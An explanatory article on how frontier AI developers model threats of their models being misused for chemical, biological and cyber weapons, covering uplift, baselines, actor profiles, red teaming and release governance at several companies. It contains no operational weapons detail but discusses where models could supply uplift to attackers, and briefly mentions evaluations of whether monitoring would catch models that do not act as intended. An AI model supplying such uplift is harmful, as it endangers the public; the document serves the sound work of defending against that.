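# Threat modelling for the misuse of frontier AI in weapons development

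## What misuse threat modelling is and what it is for

Misuse threat modelling means working out who might use an AI model to cause serious harm, what steps they would have to take, and where the model would make a difference. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) apply it mainly to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They adapted the method from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its reports are good evidence of what those firms say they do but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

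Threat modelling comes before testing because a test score means little until someone has named the attacker the model would help and the task it would help with. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) in August 2025, it tested several models on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. The best of them came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A model with this score might offer almost nothing to a trained specialist, who already has the knowledge it provides. It might also do little for a beginner with no laboratory, who lacks more than knowledge. But it might be a good deal of help to someone who has equipment and some training and no one to ask when things go wrong.

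Average scores can also mislead when several questions belong to the same task or depend on the same skill. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that fails 75% of the questions on a benchmark, but whose correct answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. Its average would look reassuring even though the model would be dangerous. An average can also exaggerate progress. If ten or twenty questions all depend on one underlying skill, a modest improvement in that skill raises the total as though the model had improved in ten or twenty places. Both cases are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark whose designers assembled it topic by topic without considering which questions belong to the same task.

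Ackerman and colleagues also object that existing benchmarks treat all adversaries alike. A state programme starts with deep expertise and would ask a model advanced questions, while a small extremist cell would ask basic ones, and the danger with the cell is that it gets anything to work at all. They also point out that much of an attack is not science, including secrecy and the choice of a target, which a test made up only of biology questions leaves out.

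Zhang's paper, a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, reviews developers' published policies and the research literature and similarly finds that assumptions about the threat actor are often implicit, inconsistent or without empirical grounding. Zhang compares writing these assumptions down in advance to the pre-analysis plan of a medical trial, in which researchers record what they will measure before they see any results. A developer that commits to its assumptions this way cannot later choose the threat actor that makes its results look best.

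### From outcome to safeguard

The terms are easier to define with a harmless example. A small company sells a sauce made from a secret recipe and wants to know whether an AI model would help someone copy it.

The threat model is the company's reasoned account of who could copy the sauce, how they could do it, and what obstacles they would face. A threat scenario is one concrete case within that account, with an actor, a goal, a pathway and the part AI might play. The threat actor is the person, group or state that analysts assume is making the attempt. Analysts describe the actor by skill, resources and aims, such as an amateur cook with a home kitchen or a food manufacturer with a chemist on the payroll. The pathway is the sequence of stages from intention to harm. In this example, stage A is buying a jar, stage B is identifying the ingredients, stage C is working out the proportions and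 the cooking method, and stage D is making a batch that tasters cannot tell from the original. "End-to-end" means all four stages. Almost anyone can manage A, and most of B can be done by reading the label. C is the bottleneck because most attempts would fail there.

From there the work follows a chain, in which each link gives the next one its meaning.

| Link | What the team settles | The sauce |
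|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The harm to prevent | A rival sells a copy that customers cannot distinguish |
| Scenario | Who attempts it, by what pathway, with what help from AI | An amateur with a home kitchen and a month to spare asks a model for advice |
| Enabling capability | What the model must be able to do for the scenario to succeed | Infer proportions and method from a description of taste and texture (stage C) |
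| Test | A task that shows whether the model can do it | Amateurs try to copy a different sauce, whose recipe is public, with and without the model |
| Threshold | The result at which the developer has committed itself to act | Half of the amateurs succeed, where a tenth did before |
| Safeguard | The measure that follows | The model declines to help with this maker's recipes |

The test in the fourth row deliberately uses a different sauce. It is a proxy task, which is a harmless task that requires the same skill as the task of concern. In CBRN work, evaluators often have no other acceptable way to measure that skill.

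The Frontier Model Forum describes some analysts who start with a catastrophic event and ask how AI might enable it, and others who start with what a model can do and project how someone might abuse it. It holds that effective work combines the two approaches. In both, analysts narrow the question as they go. For example, they might narrow the subject of "AI and chemical weapons" to "help with known chemical weapons for actors of low or moderate skill", which is close to something a team can test. "Help with novel biological weapons for highly skilled actors" would require different tests.

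The Forum reserves threat modelling for risks with four features: the model adds something beyond existing tools, the damage could be severe and large in scale, a credible (though not necessarily likely) pathway leads to it, and the harm could happen too fast or be too permanent to correct. However, developers have few precedents to go on, and the Forum concedes that they must guard against becoming overly speculative.

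Thresholds in developers' policies come in two kinds. An enabling capability threshold, or simply capability threshold, is the level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm if its developer released it without further safeguards. A residual risk threshold applies to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it determines whether the developer may release the model or continue training it. A capability threshold is meaningless unless the developer can produce the threat scenario behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accordingly defines capability thresholds in terms of abilities "relevant to a threat scenario".

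The meaning of every evaluation score depends on how the test is linked to a threat scenario, but firms do not always make that link. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) presents most of the core components of threat modelling as plain instructions: state the assumptions, identify scenarios, update the model. However, it only asks companies to "consider" linking threat models to particular evaluations.

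### Two activities called red teaming

Much of this work is called red teaming, a term also used for something quite different. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines red teaming as any activity that involves "the simulation of adversary decisions or behaviors", provided that someone measures the outputs and uses them to inform or improve defences. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), the third paper in the series on biothreat benchmarks, adopts that definition. In this sense a red team is a group of people who think and plan as the attacker would, and they may do so without ever prompting the model.

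In AI companies, "red teaming" more often means trying to make a model misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines it, for frontier models, as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The company with the secret sauce could hire one group to act as the rival and work out how best to copy the product, where they would get stuck, and whether a model would help them past those points. It could hire another group to try to prompt the model to give help that its rules forbid.

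*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes techniques for attacking an AI model, which have an "effect on model", from techniques for using a model against someone or something else, which have an "effect on world". Threat modelling for weapons misuse deals with the second, but a developer needs findings on both, because a way around a model's rules adds little danger if it yields only what every actor in the scenario already has, and a scenario that depends on the model's help is much less concerning if the model reliably refuses to give it.

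Confusing the two matters in practice because a company can report hundreds of hours of red teaming in which nobody simulated an adversary. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a cybersecurity team agrees on scope and rules before it touches the system. This is a position paper arguing for merging the two professions, and teams may do preparatory work that they never publish, but the finding is consistent with Zhang's complaint about implicit actors.

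The term "red teaming" covered several activities before frontier AI developers adopted it. The Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) divides the practice into eight types, including analytical red teaming, gaming and penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system).

Threat modellers learned from military red teaming to reason from the adversary's position. The main error to avoid is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's values, perceptions and way of deciding. A microbiologist makes this mistake if she plans an imaginary attack the way she would run a research project. Threat modellers also took from military red teaming the rules that a red team should have a clear mandate and should work free of influence from the people whose plans it examines. The University at Albany has catalogued such practices and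 found consensus in the literature on both rules but no empirical validation.

Cybersecurity contributed more of the working method. Its analysts break an attack into stages, as in the diagrams known as kill chains and attack trees, write down their assumptions about an attacker's tools and skills, and expect to revise the model as attackers change their ways. Zhang notes that they build their catalogues of attacker behaviour in retrospect, from what intruders have done, but weapons misuse offers few cases to record. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues observe that, to their knowledge, nobody who designs these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the designers must rely on past cases and deduction. A CBRN threat model is therefore more conjectural than the cybersecurity models it is based on, which gives analysts all the more reason to write their assumptions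 down.

### An early account from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes a six-month project on biological risks that combined threat modelling with red teaming. Anthropic and experts with decades of experience in the field first defined threat models. They had to determine what kind of information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate the model would have to be, and how often, before its output became dangerous. The company and leading biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours testing the model.

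The second and third of these changed what counted as a bad result. Causing harm often requires combining many pieces of accurate information, so a single alarming sentence from a model is weak evidence that it is dangerous. A model that gets one step right and the next wrong may not help its user cause harm. The experts therefore looked for sustained accuracy across connected steps, and the company later developed quantitative evaluations of the model's capabilities.

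Anthropic reported that models at the time could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas it studied. It judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious actor's efforts compared with internet access alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It said both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast. Anthropic withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders could not check its judgement.

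Those findings date from 2023. By February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The later statement is more worrying, and it is more precise because it specifies the type of actor.

### Uplift and the baseline

When Anthropic compared its model with internet access alone, it was making a judgement about uplift: how much more an actor can achieve with the model than with the other resources available. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues define the term in much the same way, as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. Uplift is always a difference. For a given actor and a given task,

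uplift = (chance of success with the baseline resources and the model) − (chance of success with the baseline resources alone).

Suppose the sauce company recruits forty amateur cooks. Twenty work with cookbooks and a search engine, and two of them produce a convincing copy. The other twenty also have a new AI model, and ten succeed. Uplift is 50% minus 10%, or 40 percentage points. (These figures are invented.) If the trial used professional food chemists instead, and eighteen in twenty succeeded with or without the model, uplift in the success rate would be zero. The chemists might still finish sooner, and Ackerman and colleagues count a large saving of time as a form of uplift too. Uplift also depends on the baseline. If an older model is already free to download, and nine in twenty amateurs succeed with it, the same new model adds only five percentage points.

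The choice of baseline is therefore as much a policy decision as a measurement decision, and developers have chosen differently. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, Anthropic measured its models, before safeguards, against a fixed baseline of what was possible in 2023. Microsoft included already available open-weight models in its baseline, and Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible.

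A fixed baseline is consistent, but it ignores changes in the world and may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed. A moving baseline accounts for these changes but can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raises amateurs' success rate by five percentage points over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, yet eight releases raise the rate from 10% to 50%. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. Until developers settle it, two of them can correctly report different uplift for equally capable models.

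## How the work is organised inside AI developers

Somebody inside each company has to choose the baseline, the threat actors and the result that should cause alarm. OpenAI and Meta have formal policies that set out who approves these choices and who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have formal policies too, but they describe much of the daily work on weapons risks in blog posts and job advertisements. An advertisement shows only what a company wanted an employee to do, since the company may never have hired anyone or the job may have turned out differently.

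| Company | Who writes the scenarios | Who tests | Who can delay a release | What outsiders do not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A threat modeller, with the biology and cyber leads | In-house evaluators, sometimes with outside testers | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Details that OpenAI redacts for safety or to protect intellectual property |
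| Anthropic | Weapons specialists and the Safeguards team | Safeguards and the Frontier Red Team, with government and private partners | Its account of Safeguards names no one | How the two teams divide the work |
| Google DeepMind | Subject experts, perhaps under a CBRNE threat modelling lead | The same experts, with research engineers | "Executive decision-makers", whom its advertisement does not name | How much weight those executives give to the experts' advice |
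| Meta | Staff and outside experts in periodic workshops | In-house evaluators, with outside experts "when appropriate" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | The steps and tasks within each scenario |

### Who writes and who tests

OpenAI planned to have a generalist write its threat models. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an undated job advertisement on the company's site, is for a post in Preparedness, the research team that works on the most extreme threats from AI. The threat modeller develops and maintains threat models for every kind of misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, and for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. The company asks for deep experience in threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, but not for a degree in biology or chemistry. The scientific detail presumably comes from the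 Bio and Cyber Leads, who work with the threat modeller to estimate how much risk would remain with the planned safeguards in place.

The threat modeller also works with the staff who build capability evaluations to make sure the tests cover the severe risks in the threat models. The modeller must also explain to colleagues when and why the company needs an expensive safeguard. Some colleagues will oppose a safeguard that blocks legitimate chemists or delays a launch, and the threat scenario is the main argument for it.

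Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews and approves the threat model for each category of risk that OpenAI tracks. Before a release, the group receives a report on the model's capabilities, and it can ask for a "deep dive" with expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Because the group reviews the assumptions before the tests and also sees the results, it is harder for anyone to adjust the assumptions to suit a result.

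Since May 2026 OpenAI's threat modellers have had to work with two definitions of serious harm. The Preparedness Framework covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition, so a team that wrote scenarios only for the first would leave out some of the risks the company is legally required to address.

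Anthropic appears to give one specialist more of the work, from threat modelling to enforcement. A job board for government-relations professionals carries a copy of the company's April advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026). The person in this post writes threat models for chemical weapons and explosives, designs evaluations, and helps engineers build systems to detect misuse. They also review users' traffic for violations and respond when colleagues escalate a dangerous query. Anthropic looked for a relevant doctorate and at least five to eight years of experience in defence against such weapons.

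Reviewing user traffic helps threat modellers write scenarios. They have few past cases of weapons misuse to learn from, and users' requests are among the few direct signs of what people would attempt with a model. However, the sample is skewed towards careless users, who are easier to notice than careful ones.

The duties in the advertisement largely match those of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which includes experts in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the company defines threat models for CBRNE risks, tests uplift in partnership with government bodies and private industry, and checks how well its safeguards perform against those threat models. Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in its models. The 2025 document does not mention that team, so it is unclear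 which team would be responsible for a scenario both had worked on.

At Google DeepMind, subject experts do much of the work. The company's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, in which in-house biologists and security experts work with outside partners. *Chemist (FTC)*, its advertisement for a 12-month fixed-term contract, describes one such expert's job in more detail. The chemist simulates adversaries, designs evaluations and helps to run them, revises the company's internal classification of harms, and briefs executives. The chemist works with research engineers and experts in the other CBRN fields.

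In July 2026 Effective Altruism's jobs site, the *Opportunities Board*, listed a vacancy for a CBRNE threat modelling lead at Google DeepMind in London. The site's description of the duties is machine-written, so it is weak evidence of what the job involves. The job title alone suggests that the company wanted someone to coordinate threat models across the experts' separate fields, which would make its arrangement more like OpenAI's.

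Meta treats threat modelling as a periodic exercise and does not mention a permanent team for it. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, commits Meta to holding workshops at which staff and, where relevant, outside specialists look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. If they find any, Meta designs new assessments to test for them. A workshop can bring together people whom no company could employ full time, but scenarios may become outdated between workshops if nobody has the job of revising them. Meta reduces this risk by running a further exercise when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, and usually another before release to judge what risk remains once safeguards are in place.

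### Who can delay a release

None of these documents gives a threat modeller the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can find a model's safeguards inadequate, ask for more tests, or recommend releasing the model under different conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, which can include accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms.

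An objection from the group therefore delays a release only if the chief executive accepts it or the board intervenes. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. This is a real check, but its value depends on how soon the committee hears of a disagreement, because the board cannot recall a model's files once OpenAI has released them for download. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks that European rules cover.

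These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded under the existing framework that the model had reached that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The case concerned cyberattacks, but OpenAI's biological and chemical assessments go through the same advisory group and final decision-maker.

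Meta gives the release decision to two officers, but its rules for them are not quite consistent. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, based on tests that typically use a version without safeguards. One passage of Meta's framework then lets either officer approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Another requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director. Under the second passage, the Director could not release a model over the Chief AI Officer's objection. Neither passage makes clear whether the Director could block a release that the Chief AI Officer wanted.

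Google DeepMind's chemist would advise on "Go/No-Go" decisions, and the company describes the role as pivotal in deciding when and how it releases its most advanced systems. But the chemist could only try to persuade the executives who receive the briefing, and those executives make the decision.

In its account of Safeguards, Anthropic does not identify who can hold back a release, but it describes a test that changed a product. Evaluators found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could increase the production and distribution of spam. Before launching the tool, the company developed new ways to detect this and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. The example concerns spam rather than weapons, and Anthropic does not say whether the launch date moved, but the testers' findings did reach the people building the product in time to affect it.

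### What the companies keep back

Meta is the most explicit about what it withholds. It publishes a short description of each chemical and biological threat scenario, with some examples of the capabilities that would enable it, but leaves out the full list of steps, tasks and capabilities while it decides how to balance transparency with security. In its reports on individual models, it also redacts trade secrets and whatever the law requires or allows it to withhold, and commits to explaining its redactions as far as it safely can. OpenAI may also redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property.

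Developers have good reasons to withhold details of weapons scenarios, since a careful account of where attempts fail could help someone succeed. But a company could reveal how many people work on its CBRN threat models, or how often executives overruled their advisers, without helping anyone build a weapon. OpenAI promises to keep an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations on capability levels. It also promises to publish its reasons for a release. However, it does not promise in the framework to tell the public when its leadership has gone against the group's advice, which is what outsiders would most need to know to judge whether that advice affects decisions.

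### Choices in building a team

A company must decide how closely its scenario writers should work with the evaluators who run the tests. If they share a team, or one person does both jobs, the tests are more likely to measure what the scenario requires, and an evaluator who finds a stage ambiguous can ask about it the same day. However, the scenario writers may start to favour scenarios that are easy to test, or revise an assumption after seeing an awkward result. A separate team is less likely to do this, and the military tradition of red teaming favours such independence. But a separate team may also write scenarios that no evaluator can turn into a test.

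OpenAI's arrangement is a reasonable compromise in principle, because the threat modeller works closely with evaluators and a different group approves the result. The approval is most useful if it comes before testing. A smaller developer could get much of the same benefit by having a colleague from outside the project sign and date the scenarios before anyone runs the model.

Whether a company hires permanent staff or contractors depends partly on how often it needs a given specialist. It may need an expert in one class of weapon for a few months before a major release and rarely afterwards. A scientist on a short contract can also return to a laboratory and keep up with the field. Google DeepMind gives no reason for offering its chemist a fixed term, but either reason would explain it.

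Threat models need upkeep, and when a contractor leaves, the team loses the unwritten reasons why it ranked one pathway above another. Departing contractors also take sensitive knowledge with them. Contractors who hope for a renewal may hesitate to advise against a release. OpenAI's one-year terms for members of the Safety Advisory Group carry a milder form of this risk, since the leadership that receives the group's advice also decides who stays on it. A sensible approach is to have permanent employees maintain the threat models as a whole and to hire specialists on contract for particular scenarios.

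Companies also differ over how much of the work needs a weapons specialist. Only someone with laboratory experience is likely to know which written instructions would fail in practice, or to notice that a model's confident answer is wrong. But specialists are prone to assuming that attackers think as they do, and a chemist may have no special insight into the non-scientific parts of an attack. Generalists can more easily compare scenarios across fields and notice, for example, that the biology team has assumed a well-funded group while the chemistry team has assumed a lone amateur.

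The job advertisements suggest that companies want both kinds of expertise. Anthropic looked for a chemist or engineer who also had years of experience in weapons defence. Google DeepMind accepts classified or internal reports in place of published papers from candidates with a background in national security. OpenAI cautions that the outside specialists who advise its Safety Advisory Group may not be experts in AI, and treats their opinions as part of the evidence. A team with only one kind of expert should have its scenarios reviewed by the other kind, since each will miss different errors.

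Developers also choose whether the threat modelling team reports to research or to risk management. A research team gets early access to models and understands how to draw out their full abilities, so it is less likely to underestimate what an attacker could do. It may also share managers with the people who want to release the model. A risk management or compliance team is more independent of those people and usually keeps better records, but it may see a model late and depend on researchers to explain the results.

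OpenAI places its threat modeller in a safety research team, while its legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The advisory group, the heads of Preparedness and security, and several other executives can propose changes to the framework. Meta has a Director of Alignment and Risk who reports to the Chief AI Officer, and a separate governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. Google DeepMind's chemist belongs to a team called Responsible Development & Innovation, and Anthropic advertised its chemical weapons post as a policy job. Whether a team can take a disagreement to someone with no stake in the release date would be a better guide to its independence than job titles are. At OpenAI and Meta, this would mainly mean going to the board.

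### Outside partners

Companies need governments most for nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It therefore lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a research subject, without the formal capability thresholds it sets for biology and chemistry. Meta accepts that it will have to work with government officials on certain catastrophic risks, because only they have the necessary knowledge.

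An official with access to classified information may be able to tell a company that its threat scenario contains a mistake, but not what the mistake is. The company may then have to change its threat model without being able to check the correction.

In the United States, the main government contact for AI developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. Both test developers' models, sometimes before release. The US national laboratories, some of which design and maintain nuclear weapons, have expertise that neither body could easily build. Developers also recruit from the laboratories, and Anthropic listed experience with national laboratories, defence contractors or international inspectorates as an advantage for its chemical weapons post.

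In autumn 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give it access to Gemini and specialised scientific models. If the companies provide the full amount, two of the developers whose models most need scrutiny will have supplied two thirds of the lab's funding. This need not distort its research, but it makes the lab a poor substitute for an independent judge of those companies' threat models unless its rules prevent its funders from influencing its findings.

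Private evaluators are also gaining deeper access. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers them access to unfinished models, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, as each evaluation requires. Their assignments are to examine whether models act as their developers intend and whether monitoring would catch models that do not. None of the four is assigned to review weapons scenarios, but a CBRN reviewer with the right security clearance could use similar access to check whether each test matches the scenario it is supposed to represent.

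AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to involve outside partners. OpenAI "may" seek independent opinions, and Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate". A company that expected an unwelcome opinion could decide not to ask for it. Neither company gives an outside partner a vote on whether to release a model.

### The dispute over hiring weapons experts

The recruitment of weapons specialists drew wider attention in March 2026, when the BBC reported that Anthropic was looking for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives and that OpenAI had a similar vacancy. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) relayed the report and said the companies wanted to prevent their models from helping users make dangerous weapons.

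The case against such hiring is that gathering weapons expertise in a company to prevent misuse creates a new danger. The specialists write down how an attack might work and where it would probably fail, and they ask a model dangerous questions to test what it can answer. A thief or a disgruntled or careless employee could release the results. Few private companies outside the defence industry have experience protecting such material.

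Anthropic says it needs people who can recognise harmful information to keep its models from giving it out. A spokesperson called this work "central to responsible development" in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*, an article about a series of vacancies for such people. The company also said it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test models before release, and names the harm in the job title to attract the right candidates.

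Anthropic has the better argument on the need for expertise. A layperson cannot judge whether a model's answers stay accurate over many connected steps. Without specialists, a company would have to block far more legitimate chemistry and biology, or guess which answers matter. Semafor also writes in its summary that the new employee would help to "train" Claude, which could give the impression that the company wants to teach its model about weapons. The duties in Anthropic's advertisement are to find out what information the model already has, detect misuse and design limits on what it will provide.

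The experts needed for this work do not all have to be employed by AI companies. Governments already employ people with this knowledge in institutions built to keep secrets, and companies could send them more of the sensitive testing. But pay may be attracting experts to the companies instead. Anthropic offered between $245,000 and $285,000 for its chemical weapons post, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of up to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. If companies hire many of the people who could have reviewed their work from outside, their own threat models may improve while independent review gets weaker.

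The Next Web makes a different criticism, that because the United States has no comprehensive AI safety law, the companies that build the most dangerous capabilities also decide how to restrict them. This criticism would apply however well the specialists did their work and kept it secret. A chemist hired to find dangerous capabilities can report one to an executive, but the executive still decides whether to release the model. In support, the article says that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. That figure does not show where weapons specialists work, but the criticism does not depend on it.

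## Writing a threat scenario step by step

Executives, evaluators and outside reviewers can check a threat scenario only if it is specific. Writers can first choose the outcome, then describe the actor, lay out the stages that lead from the actor to the outcome, and mark the stages where a model could help. They will usually have to revise earlier steps at least once, because a new fact about the actor can change the stages and sometimes the outcome too.

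### Fixing the outcome

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then identifies scenarios that could lead to them, the capabilities that would enable those scenarios, and tests for those capabilities. It chose this order because outcomes change more slowly than models do. A list of worrying abilities needs revision with every new generation of models, whereas a mass-casualty attack would be as terrible in ten years as today.

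Meta's framework covers only outcomes that meet four criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum reserves threat modelling for risks with four similar features. One of Meta's criteria is that the outcome must be plausible, meaning that analysts can trace a causal pathway to it and define at least one scenario that a team could simulate. This excludes vague fears, but it can also exclude a real danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta therefore describes other outcomes that need more research, and admits that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

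The outcome must also be catastrophic, with effects that are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. This excludes most crime. The criterion sets no minimum number of deaths, so analysts could disagree about whether a case meets it. Scenario writers can avoid this dispute by adopting a figure, as OpenAI has done.

"Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people would feel the effects immediately, or that nobody would have a feasible way to prevent them. A harm that takes weeks to unfold therefore still qualifies if no one could halt it. The phrase excludes gradual harms that society could correct as they develop, which Meta handles through other safety processes.

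"Net new" is the hardest criterion to apply. An outcome is net new if nobody could currently bring it about, as described, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This excludes anything the actor could do just as well with a library and a search engine. The description includes the outcome's scale, its cost and who is responsible, so an attack that has long been within reach of a state would be net new if an amateur could now carry it out, or if its cost fell from $10 million to $50,000. Writers therefore cannot judge whether an outcome is net new until they have described the actor. They should compare outcomes with a world without general-purpose AI, since a baseline that included rival models would allow risk creep.

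A team that cannot write every scenario at once must choose where to begin. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for starting with biology. The effects of a biological attack could spread far beyond the initial target, unlike those of more localized weapons. Equipment and supplies have also become cheaper and easier to obtain, so the difficulty of getting them protects the public less than it used to.

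Neither reason shows that an attack is likely. Anthropic describes the risk as low probability and high impact, and says that its own staff debate how large it is. The second reason supports concern about AI only if a model adds something the actor lacks. If materials are less of an obstacle, knowledge and skill account for more of the remaining difficulty, and a model might supply those. But if the knowledge is already easy to find, the model adds little. Analysts can only judge how much a model adds by examining one stage at a time, for a particular actor.

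### Describing the actor

Many published descriptions of threat actors are too vague to use. Zhang collected every description of a CBRN or cyber threat actor in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described none. The CBRN passage in Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", a description that fits most people. Magic, which develops AI for programming, was much more specific about cyberattacks. It described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. From this, an evaluator knows roughly how long to run a test and how much to spend on it, and can decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred.

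Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or a few who share all the work | An institution of at least 100 people that retains knowledge when members leave |
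| Operational infrastructure | Uses what is open to the public | Runs large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

The tiers for money and time draw on records of past attacks. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. Among 272 American cases with usable dates, about 5% of attackers planned for less than a day, and 98% finished within three years. These figures are useful for spotting an implausible actor, but they come from terrorism in general, and an attempt to build an unconventional weapon could well cost more and take longer. Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary because so few cases exist.

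All six attributes describe what an actor can do. A scenario also needs the actor's aims and risk tolerance, because they determine which options the actor would take. In *Attack Trees*, Bruce Schneier (1999) observes that organised criminals may be willing to go to jail and terrorists may be willing to die, whereas bored graduate students studying a system's security usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. If the actor would give up the first time an official questioned them, the scenario should include that.

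An actor's aims also determine what counts as success. According to Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a researcher who wants replicable results may insist on doing things properly, while a malicious actor may accept something cheaper and less precise. A scientist who falls into mirror-imaging may therefore add stages that the actor would skip. Companies have little direct evidence about aims, and Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more about threat actors' plans and intentions.

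The kinds of help that matter depend on the actor. Zhang gives the example of a lone extremist with graduate training, access to a shared university laboratory, several months to spare and very little money. This person already has the relevant knowledge, so a model that recites facts would add little, but one that helps with planning and logistics might add more. Zhang contrasts this actor with five cybercriminals who have more money and more skill with AI, but know little about their target and want a quick payoff. They would gain most from a model that fills gaps in their knowledge. The two cases call for different tests, even though "moderately capable" would describe both.

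The two examples differ in both the type of attack and the actor, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the actor. A cleaner comparison keeps the pathway fixed and changes one attribute of the actor at a time. If the lone extremist loses access to the laboratory, advice on planning helps much less, because they have nowhere to carry out the plan. With two more years, the same person could learn from failures and might manage without the model.

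### Laying out the pathway

The simplest way to lay out a pathway is as a line of stages. Cybersecurity analysts call this a kill chain, after a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides a cyberattack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An attacker has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one. Writing a scenario as a kill chain makes it hard to jump from intention to harm without explaining what happens in between. But a kill chain can't show alternatives, such as two ways of completing the third stage.

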